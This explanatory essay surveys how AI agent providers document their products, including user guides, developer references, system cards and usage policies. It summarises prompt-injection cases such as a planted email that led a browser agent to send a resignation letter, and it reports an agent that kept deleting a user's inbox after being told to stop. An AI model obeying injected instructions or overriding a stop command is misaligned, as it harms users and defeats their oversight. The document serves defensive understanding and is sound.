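# Official documentation for AI agent products: user guides, developer references and system cards

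## What providers publish about AI agents and for whom

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, but an agent can also open the shop's website, fill in the refund form and submit it. Providers, the companies that sell agents, publish help pages that teach customers to use the product, technical references that cover building and configuration, and safety reports, usually called system cards, that give the results of the provider's tests.

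Researchers disagree about what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, uses four working tests rather than settling the question. To qualify, a system must do most of a task without continuous input from its user. It must break a broad goal into steps, which in practice means at least three tool uses on its own. It must also be able to change something outside the conversation and handle instructions that leave details open. Of the 30 products, twelve were chat applications with tools attached, five worked mainly in a browser or on a device, and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks.

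### One inbox, several sources of risk

Claude in Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that can take on tasks like reading a user's morning email and replying where needed. It views the page, clicks, types and moves between sites, using the user's existing logins.

Customers use an agent product, which combines a model with a harness, permissions, safeguards and an interface. The model is the trained neural network that reads text or screenshots and produces the next step. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions. For example, when the model produces a request to open a message, the harness opens it and passes the text back. This loop repeats until the work is finished. Permissions determine which accounts and sites the agent can access and which actions it can take.

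The agent may send a reply to the wrong person by mistake. It may also meet a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. Anthropic's 2026 launch post, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for Claude to forward the user's other emails to the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own tests of the agent in its Atlas browser. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, followed its instructions and sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive.

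A better model might have ignored that email, but an agent without permission to send mail could not have sent a resignation on anyone's behalf, however its model interpreted the message. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites a task doesn't require and to avoid broad requests, such as asking it to review their email and do whatever is needed.

The harness matters just as much. In January 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the standing instructions that OpenAI's harness gave to Operator, an earlier browser agent. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the passage that required a person's final confirmation before any step with outside effects, such as sending a message. A pause for a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it is called an approval. Without that passage, the same model would probably send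 more emails unasked. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, thought the leaked text was better documentation than anything official.

An approval is one kind of safeguard, a protection that the provider adds to a model or product. Other safeguards include sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the damage an agent can do, and classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs or actions into safe and unsafe. Claude in Chrome uses a classifier that compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks actions that do not match. With this check, Anthropic lets the agent act without asking each time, although users can turn manual approval back on.

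The usual measure of how much such layers help is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Anthropic reported in its launch post for Claude Opus 5 that, with no added safeguards, 3.8 percent of the attacks that reached the model succeeded. With the classifier and a set of "probes", detectors that scan incoming content for injections, no attack on the same model succeeded. On the same evaluation, however, the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 lowered the rate for the older Claude Opus 4.5 only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. Readers therefore learn little from a provider's statement that it has a safeguard unless they also see a measurement of its effect.

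Agent-specific evaluations, which test the safety of an agent with its tools and harness rather than the model alone, are therefore valuable. Staufer and colleagues found such evaluations for only four of the 30 agents they studied. Testing by a third party, such as a government institute or an independent evaluator, adds a check on the provider's own account.

### The documents and their readers

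Someone deciding whether to let an agent into an inbox may need several documents, written for quite different people.

| Document | Main reader | Decision it serves | Usual contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post | Prospective customers, journalists | Whether to try the product | New abilities, price plans, selected test results | Product and communications staff |
| User guide | People who use the agent and need no technical knowledge | Which tasks to hand over, which approvals to keep | Set-up steps, permissions, warnings | Support and product staff |
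| Usage policy | Every customer | Whether a particular use is allowed | Prohibited uses, rules for sensitive fields, enforcement | Legal and policy staff |
| Administrator guide | IT and security staff at a customer | Whether to admit the agent to an organisation, and within what limits | Approved sites, access by role, logging | Product and security staff |
| Developer reference | People who build or configure agents | How to connect the agent to tools and contain it | Tool definitions, settings, code samples, security advice | Engineers and technical writers |
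| System card | Researchers, regulators, journalists, large customers | Whether the tested risks are acceptable | Safety tests, risks, safeguards, known limits | Safety and research staff |
| Safety framework | Regulators, researchers, the provider's own managers | When a model may go out, and with which protections | Capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers | Safety and policy leadership |
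| Risk report | Regulators, boards, researchers | Whether the risk that remains is tolerable | Ways that harm could occur, evidence, the provider's overall judgement | Safety researchers, sometimes with outside reviewers |
| Incident notice | Affected customers, authorities, the public | What to fix, switch off or watch | What happened, who was affected, the remedy | Security, legal and communications staff |

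Companies seldom name the people who write these documents, so the authorship given in the table is mostly inferred from the documents' contents. OpenAI, for example, signs its system cards with only the company's name.

The types also overlap a good deal. The Claude in Chrome launch post contains attack success rates that a reader might expect only in a system card, while set-up instructions for administrators are elsewhere. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) includes usage policy in the form of guidelines on how the company's general rules apply to an agent, with bans on impersonating people without consent and on automating stock trades. Some launch posts also do more than advertise. When Anthropic announced its Chrome pilot in August 2025, Willison had just predicted that nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely, but still gave the company credit because most of the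 announcement and its support article dealt with security risks.

System cards need to be read together with safety frameworks, because a card may rate a model "Medium" or "High" for some danger, but only the framework sets out what follows from that rating. On the web page for the Operator card, published in January, OpenAI stated the rule then in force, which was that it could deploy only models that scored "Medium" or below after safeguards. Operator qualified because it scored "Medium" for persuasion and "Low" for everything else. Six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it chose to treat as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. *ChatGPT agent System Card* explains the choice as a precaution taken without definitive evidence, and the rating activated a set of safeguards under the framework as it then stood. A reader who knew only the January rule might have thought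 that a "High" rating barred release.

Anthropic's framework influenced when it released computer use, the ability to operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. At the time, its models needed only "AI Safety Level 2" safeguards. Anthropic argued that it was better to deal with the problems of computer use at that stage than to add the ability later to a model with far more serious risks. This is a reasonable argument about timing, but customers can't use it to estimate how often the agent will make mistakes.

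OpenAI's system cards describe safety metrics at launch, while a separate web page shares results on an ongoing basis, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. System cards can also change after release. For example, OpenAI revised its *GPT-5.5 System Card* on April 24, 2026 to add information about safeguards for developers' access to the model.

### From model cards to cards for agents

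The system card descends from the much shorter model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They had in mind the failure of commercial face recognition systems to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Users had discovered such flaws only after release, whereas makers of electronic components had long supplied datasheets on how their parts perform under different conditions.

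A model card has nine sections, running from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. Its main innovation was to break results down by group, and by combinations of groups, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the passage on uses outside the model's scope. Mitchell and colleagues meant the card for several kinds of reader. Developers could use it to compare models, policymakers to learn how a system might fail, and people affected by a model without their consent to seek a remedy. But their two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments, which produce scores and cannot take actions such as sending an email.

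Products often contain more than one model, so IBM researchers proposed FactSheets in 2019 to document whole AI services. According to the survey *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the provider describes the service's purpose, accuracy, safety and security in a FactSheet, which consumers examine.

Meta introduced its own version in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a short paper by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, explains the reasoning. A social media feed depends on many models, some of which take the outputs of others as inputs, along with ordinary software and human reviewers. A separate card for each model would leave out how these parts interact. Their system card therefore opens with a diagram of the whole system, links to the cards for the underlying models, and walks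 through an example input step by step. Procope and colleagues also warned that a detailed account of how a system works can help people attack it, which remains a concern, and suggested giving different readers different levels of access.

Meta still maintains system cards in this style. Its *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, explains in plain language how several models choose and rank what people see. It is a different kind of document from the safety reports that are now also called system cards.

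OpenAI did the most to change the meaning of "system card" to a report on a system's dangers and what the provider had done about them. In a footnote to its *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, the company credited both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and counted usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. The contents were very different from those of earlier cards on feed ranking. OpenAI compared an early GPT-4 that had few protections with the version it launched, drew on more than 50 outside experts, and had the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The preliminary answer was "probably not yet".

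Providers next began to publish cards for agents, at first as part of the documentation for models. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 introduced computer use in an update to the card for the Claude 3 models. The agent was weak by later standards, completing 14.9 percent of the tasks in a standard test of computer work, against about 72 percent for people. Anthropic's safety staff looked for ways to abuse the new ability, and the US and UK AI safety institutes tested the model before release. Whoever deployed the agent was still responsible for much of the protection against prompt injection. Anthropic recommended a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from the user's own), limited access to sensitive data, restricted internet access, and a human in the loop for sensitive tasks.

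The Operator card of January 2025 is about the product. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them, and organised its safeguards around three possible sources of harm: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, and a website that attacks. The last two are a bigger concern for a system that reads and sends email, where they are most of the problem, than for one that only answers questions. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), for an agent that carries out online research, added privacy and the ability to run code to the list of risks. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had to cover a browser, a terminal and connections to outside services such as Google Drive in a single product.

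Providers have never settled on consistent names for these documents. *Knowledge Cards* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the textbook division, in which model cards describe behaviour, data cards describe training data, and system cards describe the risks of a deployed system. But according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose as system cards, and Google favours model cards with separate safety documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists model cards, system cards and addenda side by side. A document's title is therefore not a reliable guide to its contents.

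Outsiders have also begun to write cards. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents and corrections from the companies. Such cards can contain little detail; in the AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, a card from the previous edition, the entry under monitoring and shutdown procedures is Anthropic's advice to run the agent on a virtual machine.

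### What an outsider would need to find out

The Operator system card lets someone without inside access make a fair attempt at judging what the agent might do when handling email, how often, and what would stop it. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday requests, including email management and purchases. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and they included an email sent to the wrong recipient, labels removed from emails in bulk, and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

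To prevent such errors, OpenAI trained the model to ask the user before taking consequential actions. In a separate test on 607 tasks, it asked in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. On email sites, the product also paused whenever the user stopped watching. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by roughly 90 percent. If that reduction applies evenly, five serious errors per hundred tasks would become one per two hundred, or about one every three weeks for a person who delegates ten tasks a day.

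This estimate is usable but uncertain. Five errors in a hundred trials are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 11 percent. The prompts reflected OpenAI's guess at what people would ask, since the product had no public users yet. The figure also excludes deliberate attacks, which OpenAI measured separately on 31 scenarios. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replaced the Operator model that had made the 13 errors with one based on its newer o3. It kept the product's name and documented the change in an addendum to the o3 system card.

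## Reading the guide for general users

Most people who give an agent access to their inbox will probably never open its system card. The provider's advice reaches them through the user guide in its help centre. Such guides contain few measurements, but they describe the product as customers receive it, with its default settings. Five questions cover most of what a reader needs from one:

- What can the agent see, and who keeps a record of it?
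- What does it do without asking?
- Which uses does the provider advise against?
- How does a user stop it?
- Who answers for the result?

### Claude in Chrome, question by question

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, as it stood on 21 November 2026, explains fairly fully what the agent can see. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and everything visible there becomes part of the conversation. Opening the side panel triggers a screenshot, so someone who opens it while viewing a hospital letter has shared the letter before typing anything. The automated check on Claude's actions can also access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of that check. The guide gives no deadline for deleting the copy. The password manager 1Password offers a safer way to enter passwords, because it can fill in a login directly without the model receiving it.

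Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the side panel. In the default mode, "Automatically approve", the action classifier replaces most approvals. Under "Manually approve", the user allows or denies each action. Under "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions. In every mode, a few actions, such as permanent deletions and granting authorisations, need explicit permission, and others, such as creating accounts, are off limits.

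Sending an email is on neither list. The lists mention email only to cover deleting emails and to ban following instructions inside them. In the default mode, Claude can therefore apparently send a reply the user has not seen, provided the classifier finds it safe and in line with the request. Anthropic only advises users to stay close or consider switching to manual approval when money, important files or messages in their name are involved.

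Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information, open work accounts with sensitive company data, or interact with sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, the last warning covers nearly every inbox and rules out drafting replies to email, which Anthropic gives as an example task in the launch post. The company presumably means something narrower, but users have to guess what. The list of blocked sites doesn't help much, since its examples are adult and piracy sites. Claude asks before it opens a financial site, but the guide mentions no similar step for webmail or a patient portal.

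The most useful recommendation is to run Claude in a separate browser profile that has no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The user only has to decide this once, and the separation keeps working when they stop paying attention.

The guide tells users to stop the task immediately if Claude brings up unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information, but it doesn't explain how to stop it or what to do about a message Claude has already sent. Revoking a site's permission in the extension settings only limits what Claude can do there afterward.

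Anthropic states that users "remain responsible for all browser actions" that Claude performs for them. This includes messages, purchases, changes to data and compliance with the terms of other websites, some of which restrict automated access. The clause has no exception for actions that a prompt injection caused, or for actions that the classifier approved and the user never saw.

### OpenAI's guides and the usage policies

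ChatGPT agent worked in a virtual browser on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT agent*, it also relied on screenshots, but took none while the user controlled the browser, for instance to type a password. The article is more specific than Anthropic's about records. Chats and screenshots stay in the user's history until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 90 days. Authorised staff and contractors may look at them to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve models. The article has no equivalent of Anthropic's responsibility clause, although every user has separately agreed to OpenAI's terms.

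The successor is a cloud browser inside ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, in its late November 2026 version, describes a more cautious default than Claude's. ChatGPT asks before it visits any new website, and again before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a payment. It also starts with none of the user's existing logins, whereas Claude in Chrome starts with all those in the current profile. Users may not expect that once they sign in to a site, the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or they clear it. They also may not expect a task to continue after they shut the computer, which many people would try first to stop the agent.

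Usage policies serve a different purpose from the safety advice, though they look like part of it. Right after its responsibility clause, Anthropic refers readers who want to know more about using agents safely to its acceptable use policy for agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*. That page lists things customers must not do to others, such as tracking people without their consent, building fake websites or flooding crisis helplines with spam, but has no advice that would help users protect their inboxes.

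OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) is similar. It sets a minimum age of 18 and forbids automated decisions about matters such as credit, housing or employment without human involvement. It also keeps the Operator card's ban on automated stock trades. Anthropic's guide has a trading rule too, but presents it as a description of how Claude behaves. OpenAI's rule applies to users, so someone who gets the agent to trade stocks has broken the policy even if the agent did not refuse. Readers should therefore check whether each rule applies to the user or the product.

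Some of these duties are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires anyone who uses Claude to rank job applicants to have a qualified person review the ranking before acting on it, and to tell the applicants that AI was involved. Users are also responsible for ensuring that whatever their agents do through tools and browsers complies with the policy.

### Three faults to look for

Safety advice can conflict with promotion. In its launch post, Anthropic recommends Claude in Chrome for internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, which it reaches through the user's existing logins. In its safety guide, the company advises against using work accounts with sensitive company data and suggests a profile without sensitive accounts. The two recommendations are compatible for some dashboards, such as one that lists meeting-room bookings, but many others hold the sensitive data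 that Anthropic warns about. A customer who read only the launch post could plan for uses that the safety guide discourages.

Rules can also conflict within a single page. The safety guide lists "Inputting sensitive data" as prohibited, but further up the page it says Claude enters sensitive information once the user confirms. Judging by the permissions guide, Anthropic probably meant that card and identity data are off limits and other sensitive information needs permission. But the permissions guide also says that Claude never pauses to ask under "Skip all approvals", yet that some actions need explicit permission in every mode. It bans purchases too, while the safety guide holds users responsible for them. Until a provider clears up such conflicts, it is safer to plan for the looser rule and assume that the agent could enter the data.

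The same list of prohibitions includes following instructions found in emails or web content. A successful prompt injection makes the model do this, so the entry must describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and can't be a guarantee. The difference matters because agents can disregard instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. Anthropic's guides don't separate the prohibitions that software enforces from those that depend on the model complying.

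Finally, pages go out of date. In early September 2026, OpenAI's article on ChatGPT agent opened with a notice that the product was no longer available. Below the notice, the article still listed the agent as "currently available" on five plans, with 40 messages a month for Plus subscribers, and usage analytics as due "in the near future". The policy page was last updated in July 2025 and still covers ongoing use of OpenAI's standalone Operator product, whose website has closed. In late November, Anthropic's guide still supported its claim about resistance to prompt injection with a test of Claude Opus 4.8, although the company had published tests of Opus 5 by August. The older result may understate or overstate the protection a customer now gets.

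Unannounced changes are harder to spot than old model names. The August version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited permanent deletion. By 12 November, deletion needed only the user's permission, so anyone relying on the earlier text would wrongly believe that Claude could not empty the trash. The 31 October version of Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* stated plainly that Claude can't filter sensitive content out of what it sees. Three weeks later, that statement was gone and the note about keeping a screenshot had appeared. Nothing in the newer text suggests that Claude had gained a filter. Neither guide lists its changes, so anyone who relies on one should save a dated copy.

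### Do people act on warnings and approval requests?

Much of this advice assumes that users will read it, notice when something is wrong and refuse at the right moment. Research on older software gives little reason to expect that they will read it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that few people pay attention to or understand the permission screens they see when installing an app, and that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Help articles probably get even less attention because people have to go and find them, although the experiments described below did not test that.

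People are also bad at noticing when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing between job candidates, to do with an agent the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6 percent noticed anything wrong and 2.7 percent identified the attack correctly, though three quarters had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Security warnings often raised people's trust in the agent, because people took them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked better interrupted the task and were easy to check. Anthropic's advice to watch for unrelated topics and unexpected websites therefore covers only the more obvious attacks, since a hijacked agent can stay on topic and produce a plausible shortlist without showing either sign.

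The approval request is supposed to be the last safeguard, but people who see many of them stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7 percent believed that they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are likely less careful than the figures suggest. However, 76.6 percent checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others.

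The largest experiment comes from a provider, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and partway through each session replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. The classifier behind the automatic mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 that it let through. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

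Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. The study covered programming commands, but the company has since extended the automatic default to most of its apps. Still, the result is consistent with ordinary use, where Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people use judgement when the question is worth the effort.

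People performed better in smaller experiments. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 percent of the overreaching ones. Some of these approvals were surely sensible, as 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 35 percent also let it read private messages. Another group wrote standing rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask", and then approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Both groups reported feeling in control.

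In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional approval request, they approved 55 percent of the unsafe ones. In a typical unsafe case, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but the request didn't show that the agent had built the file from raw invoices the user wanted to withhold.

The gap between these results and Anthropic's is probably due largely to how often unsafe or overreaching requests appeared. They made up half of all requests in one of the smaller studies and more than a third in the other, but Anthropic's testers saw only one among many routine requests. Real use is closer to Anthropic's test, and people are worse at catching rare events, so I expect manual approval of every step to protect an inbox much less than users assume.

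Better approval requests help. When Hossain and colleagues showed people the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, unsafe approvals fell to 32.5 percent. They fell to 24.2 percent when the request also stated the combined consequence of the action. The difference between those two designs could be chance, but the improvement over the conventional request is large. However, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people turned down a few more legitimate requests. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied human oversight on manipulative websites by having 22 people watch recordings of Operator using them. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, supervising the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

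Reports from actual use point to the same two weaknesses, too many approval requests and too little information in each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

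### Who should answer for the agent's actions

Critics argue that providers use warnings and terms of service to pass on a risk that customers can't manage. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the terms of generative AI services, objects that consumers carry all the liability but can't understand or control how the model produces its output, while the provider chooses the training data, configuration and set-up. The terms also disclaim any warranty, which leaves customers little basis for a dispute. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of all nine providers it compared leave responsibility for correctness and compliance with the user. The paper considers this coherent for a tool that a person supervises, but increasingly strained as agents make larger changes with less supervision.

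In Claude in Chrome's default mode, Anthropic's classifier determines whether an action goes ahead, and the user is responsible for the action but may not see it. Anthropic has also published the best evidence that users would review actions poorly if they did see them.

There is a reasonable case for telling users which choices are their responsibility. They choose the browser profile, the logins, the permission mode and the task, and they know what is in their accounts and how much harm a mistake would do, which the provider does not. Customers would be worse off if a provider said nothing about these choices for fear of seeming to shift the blame. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly divides responsibility between agent and user. It assigns the agent, as a stand-in for its designer's intent, the duty to shield users from harm and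 to resolve any problems involving third parties, and leaves the user with final responsibility for having used the service.

Users may bear less responsibility under negligence law than under the guides. Negligence depends on whether a person could have foreseen the harm, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will press the send button, but many of its other choices are much harder to foresee. According to the paper, users' liability will probably become more relevant as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. If so, the critics' complaint has some force, because a published warning could help the provider in court even if it changes nobody's behaviour. A user who had the chance to read about prompt injection will find it harder to call the result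 unforeseeable.

The more precise test in *Acting with AI* (2026) is whether the interface gave the user a meaningful chance to verify an important step before the agent took it. In its example, a user asks an agent to arrange networking at Davos, and the agent commits the user to paying for a sponsorship. The developer, the tool provider or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if the product had no spending cap or confirmation step.

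By this test, a person who leaves a bank login in Claude's browser profile against clear advice has made a real choice and can fairly be held responsible for it. Anthropic's clause treats that person the same way as someone whose agent, in the default mode, obeys a hidden instruction and sends a damaging email they had no chance to check.

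## Reading developer and administrator documentation

Anthropic sets most of the safeguards in Claude in Chrome. A company that builds its own agent on a provider's model has to set up many of its safeguards itself, and the people who deal with that agent will probably never see a guide to it. The best public evidence about such agents is in the references for developers and administrators, which cover default permissions, what data an agent can reach, what is logged, how the agent is isolated and which protections the builder must add.

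When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, operates a user's screen, several protections need no configuration. Claude can control only the applications the user has approved in that session, the terminal window is never visible to it, and pressing Esc stops the work from anywhere. Developers can add the same ability to their own products through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets outside software call the model. They then run every click in their own environment and have to write any equivalent controls themselves, so two products that use the same model can differ greatly in safety.

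### Building a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Anyone can write to this agent, and it can pay out money. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* covers such agents and uses an unauthorised refund as an example of a mistake. OpenAI wrote it for Agent Builder, a visual tool in which developers joined model calls, tools and checks into a workflow.

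OpenAI's guidance starts with developer messages, which carry the builder's standing instructions and take priority over user messages. A shop might open its developer message with the customer's name, copied automatically from an email. An attacker could then set their display name to "refund every order in full", and the model would receive those words as an instruction from the shop. OpenAI therefore tells builders to put untrusted text in user messages, where it has less authority. The text still reaches the model, and OpenAI claims only that this placement limits its influence.

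Passing data between steps in fixed fields limits the damage once a model has read a hostile email. In the shop's workflow, one model call could read the email and output only an order number, an amount and a reason from a short list. Another call, the only one with access to the refund tool, would receive only those fields. They couldn't carry an instruction to send the attacker a customer list, but they could still carry false information, such as somebody else's order number and a claim that the goods arrived damaged. Ordinary code could catch some of these lies by checking that the order belongs to the sender and that the refund doesn't exceed the price paid. OpenAI acknowledges that fixed fields and isolation greatly reduce the risk from untrusted text but don't remove it.

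Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them, for example by misreading a policy or an ambiguous request. OpenAI recommends clear instructions with worked examples, including unusual cases such as a customer who returns half of a discounted bundle. It also recommends GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, which now have successors, because they follow developers' instructions more closely and resist prompt injections better. Neither measure sets a hard limit. The model may not follow a maximum refund written into the prompt, but it can't exceed one enforced by the refund tool. OpenAI warns that agents can make mistakes or be tricked even with all its recommended protections.

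Tool approvals help guard against both attacks and mistakes. OpenAI advises builders to keep them on for every operation that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. This includes operations that only read data, since a model can leak information while looking something up. The refund agent might send a customer's whole email along with the order number when it checks an order with a payment service. OpenAI concedes that builders don't fully control what a model shares.

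The shop would have to adapt OpenAI's advice that end users confirm operations, because the end user of a refund agent is the customer who wants the money. An employee would have to approve operations instead, and would soon face the stream of routine requests that makes people careless.

Guardrails are automatic checks on incoming text. OpenAI's built-in guardrails can remove personal information, such as a phone number in a customer's email, and detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. OpenAI calls these guardrails an effective first layer but says they are not foolproof on their own.

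Finally, OpenAI recommends grading traces. A trace is the record of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning during a task, and a grader scores individual parts of it. For example, an agent may issue a correct refund without checking the delivery date. A builder who looked only at the outcome would miss the problem until a later refund went wrong. OpenAI doesn't mention a specific limit to this method, but grading a finished run can't recover money the agent has already paid out.

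This advice shows outsiders which failures OpenAI expects, but not how often they happen to builders who follow it. The AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry reports finding no published risk evaluations, safety results or third-party tests for the product. It also notes that guardrails were a component builders could add to a workflow, so an agent made with Agent Builder did not necessarily have them.

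Agent Builder is no longer available. OpenAI announced in a June 2026 update to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) that it would withdraw the tool on 30 November, along with Evals, its product for testing agents. OpenAI now files the safety advice under "Legacy APIs", but *Migrate from Agent Builder* still links to it and tells builders to keep following it.

Some of those practices may not carry over in the move. Builders could export a workflow as code and run it themselves, or have ChatGPT turn it into a workspace agent, which they configure in ordinary language. OpenAI cautions that workflows built around strict, predictable steps may not convert faithfully to a workspace agent, and that permissions need a separate review. The refund agent is this kind of workflow, since its main protection is the barrier between two model calls. Anyone assessing an agent built in Agent Builder should ask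 where it runs now and whether its owner has retested it.

### Computer use at Anthropic and Google

If the shop's billing system is too old for a direct connection, the agent could operate it through the screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and Google's reference for its Gemini models both describe setups in which the developer supplies the harness that carries out the model's clicks and keystrokes, but the two companies chose different defaults.

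| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Status in autumn 2026 | Generally available on the company's own API | Preview, with a warning about errors and security vulnerabilities |
| Scan of screenshots for prompt injection | On unless the developer asks support to turn it off | Off unless the developer turns it on |
| Response to a suspected injection | The model is steered to check where the instruction came from | Execution stops |
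| Confirmation of risky actions | The developer decides when to ask and builds the request | A built-in system decides when to ask, and the developer builds the request |

Anthropic has the safer default for prompt injection, because developers who never read the security advice still get the scan. Google's simplest code example leaves it off. But Google responds more strictly to a suspected attack. Anthropic relies on the model to check whether the instruction came from the user, and acknowledges that this may not suit products with no human in the loop. Those are also the products in which a hijacked agent is most likely to go unnoticed. A shop's customers can't tell whether the shop has opted out.

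Google provides more help with risky actions. Its built-in policies cover seven areas, including payments, sending messages and changes to sensitive records, and the system can block an action or require the user's confirmation. Developers can disable some of these policies, although Google warns that the model may still ask for confirmation.

The confirmation also depends on the developer's own code. Google's Python sample for this step prints an explanation of the risk and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. This is clearly a placeholder, but if a developer left it unchanged, the agent would approve its own payments and report to Google that the user had agreed.

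Anthropic leaves the whole confirmation step to developers but warns them that Claude can return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and another click. If a developer asks for approval only after the whole batch has run, the agent may already have filled in and submitted a refund. Anthropic therefore recommends a check before each action. It also asks developers to tell end users about the risks and get their consent before enabling computer use.

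Both companies recommend running the agent in a virtual machine or a container (a lighter form of isolation) and restricting the sites it can visit. Google notes that a list of permitted sites is more secure than a list of blocked ones. It also expects developers to keep their own logs of prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety decisions and the actions carried out. Developers may need these logs to find out why an agent took an action, such as paying a refund.

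Passwords are harder to deal with. Anthropic advises developers to avoid giving the model login details, but its *Computer use tool* explains how to put a username and password in the prompt when a task requires them, and warns that logins increase the risk from prompt injection. A billing system will almost certainly require a login, so the shop would have to accept that risk.

These references describe the protections, but readers have to look elsewhere for evidence of how well they work. Anthropic publishes attack success rates in launch posts and system cards. Google said it had trained Gemini 3.5 Flash against prompt injection, but The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that the company had not published research or results from simulated attacks to support the claim.

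### What administrators can limit and log

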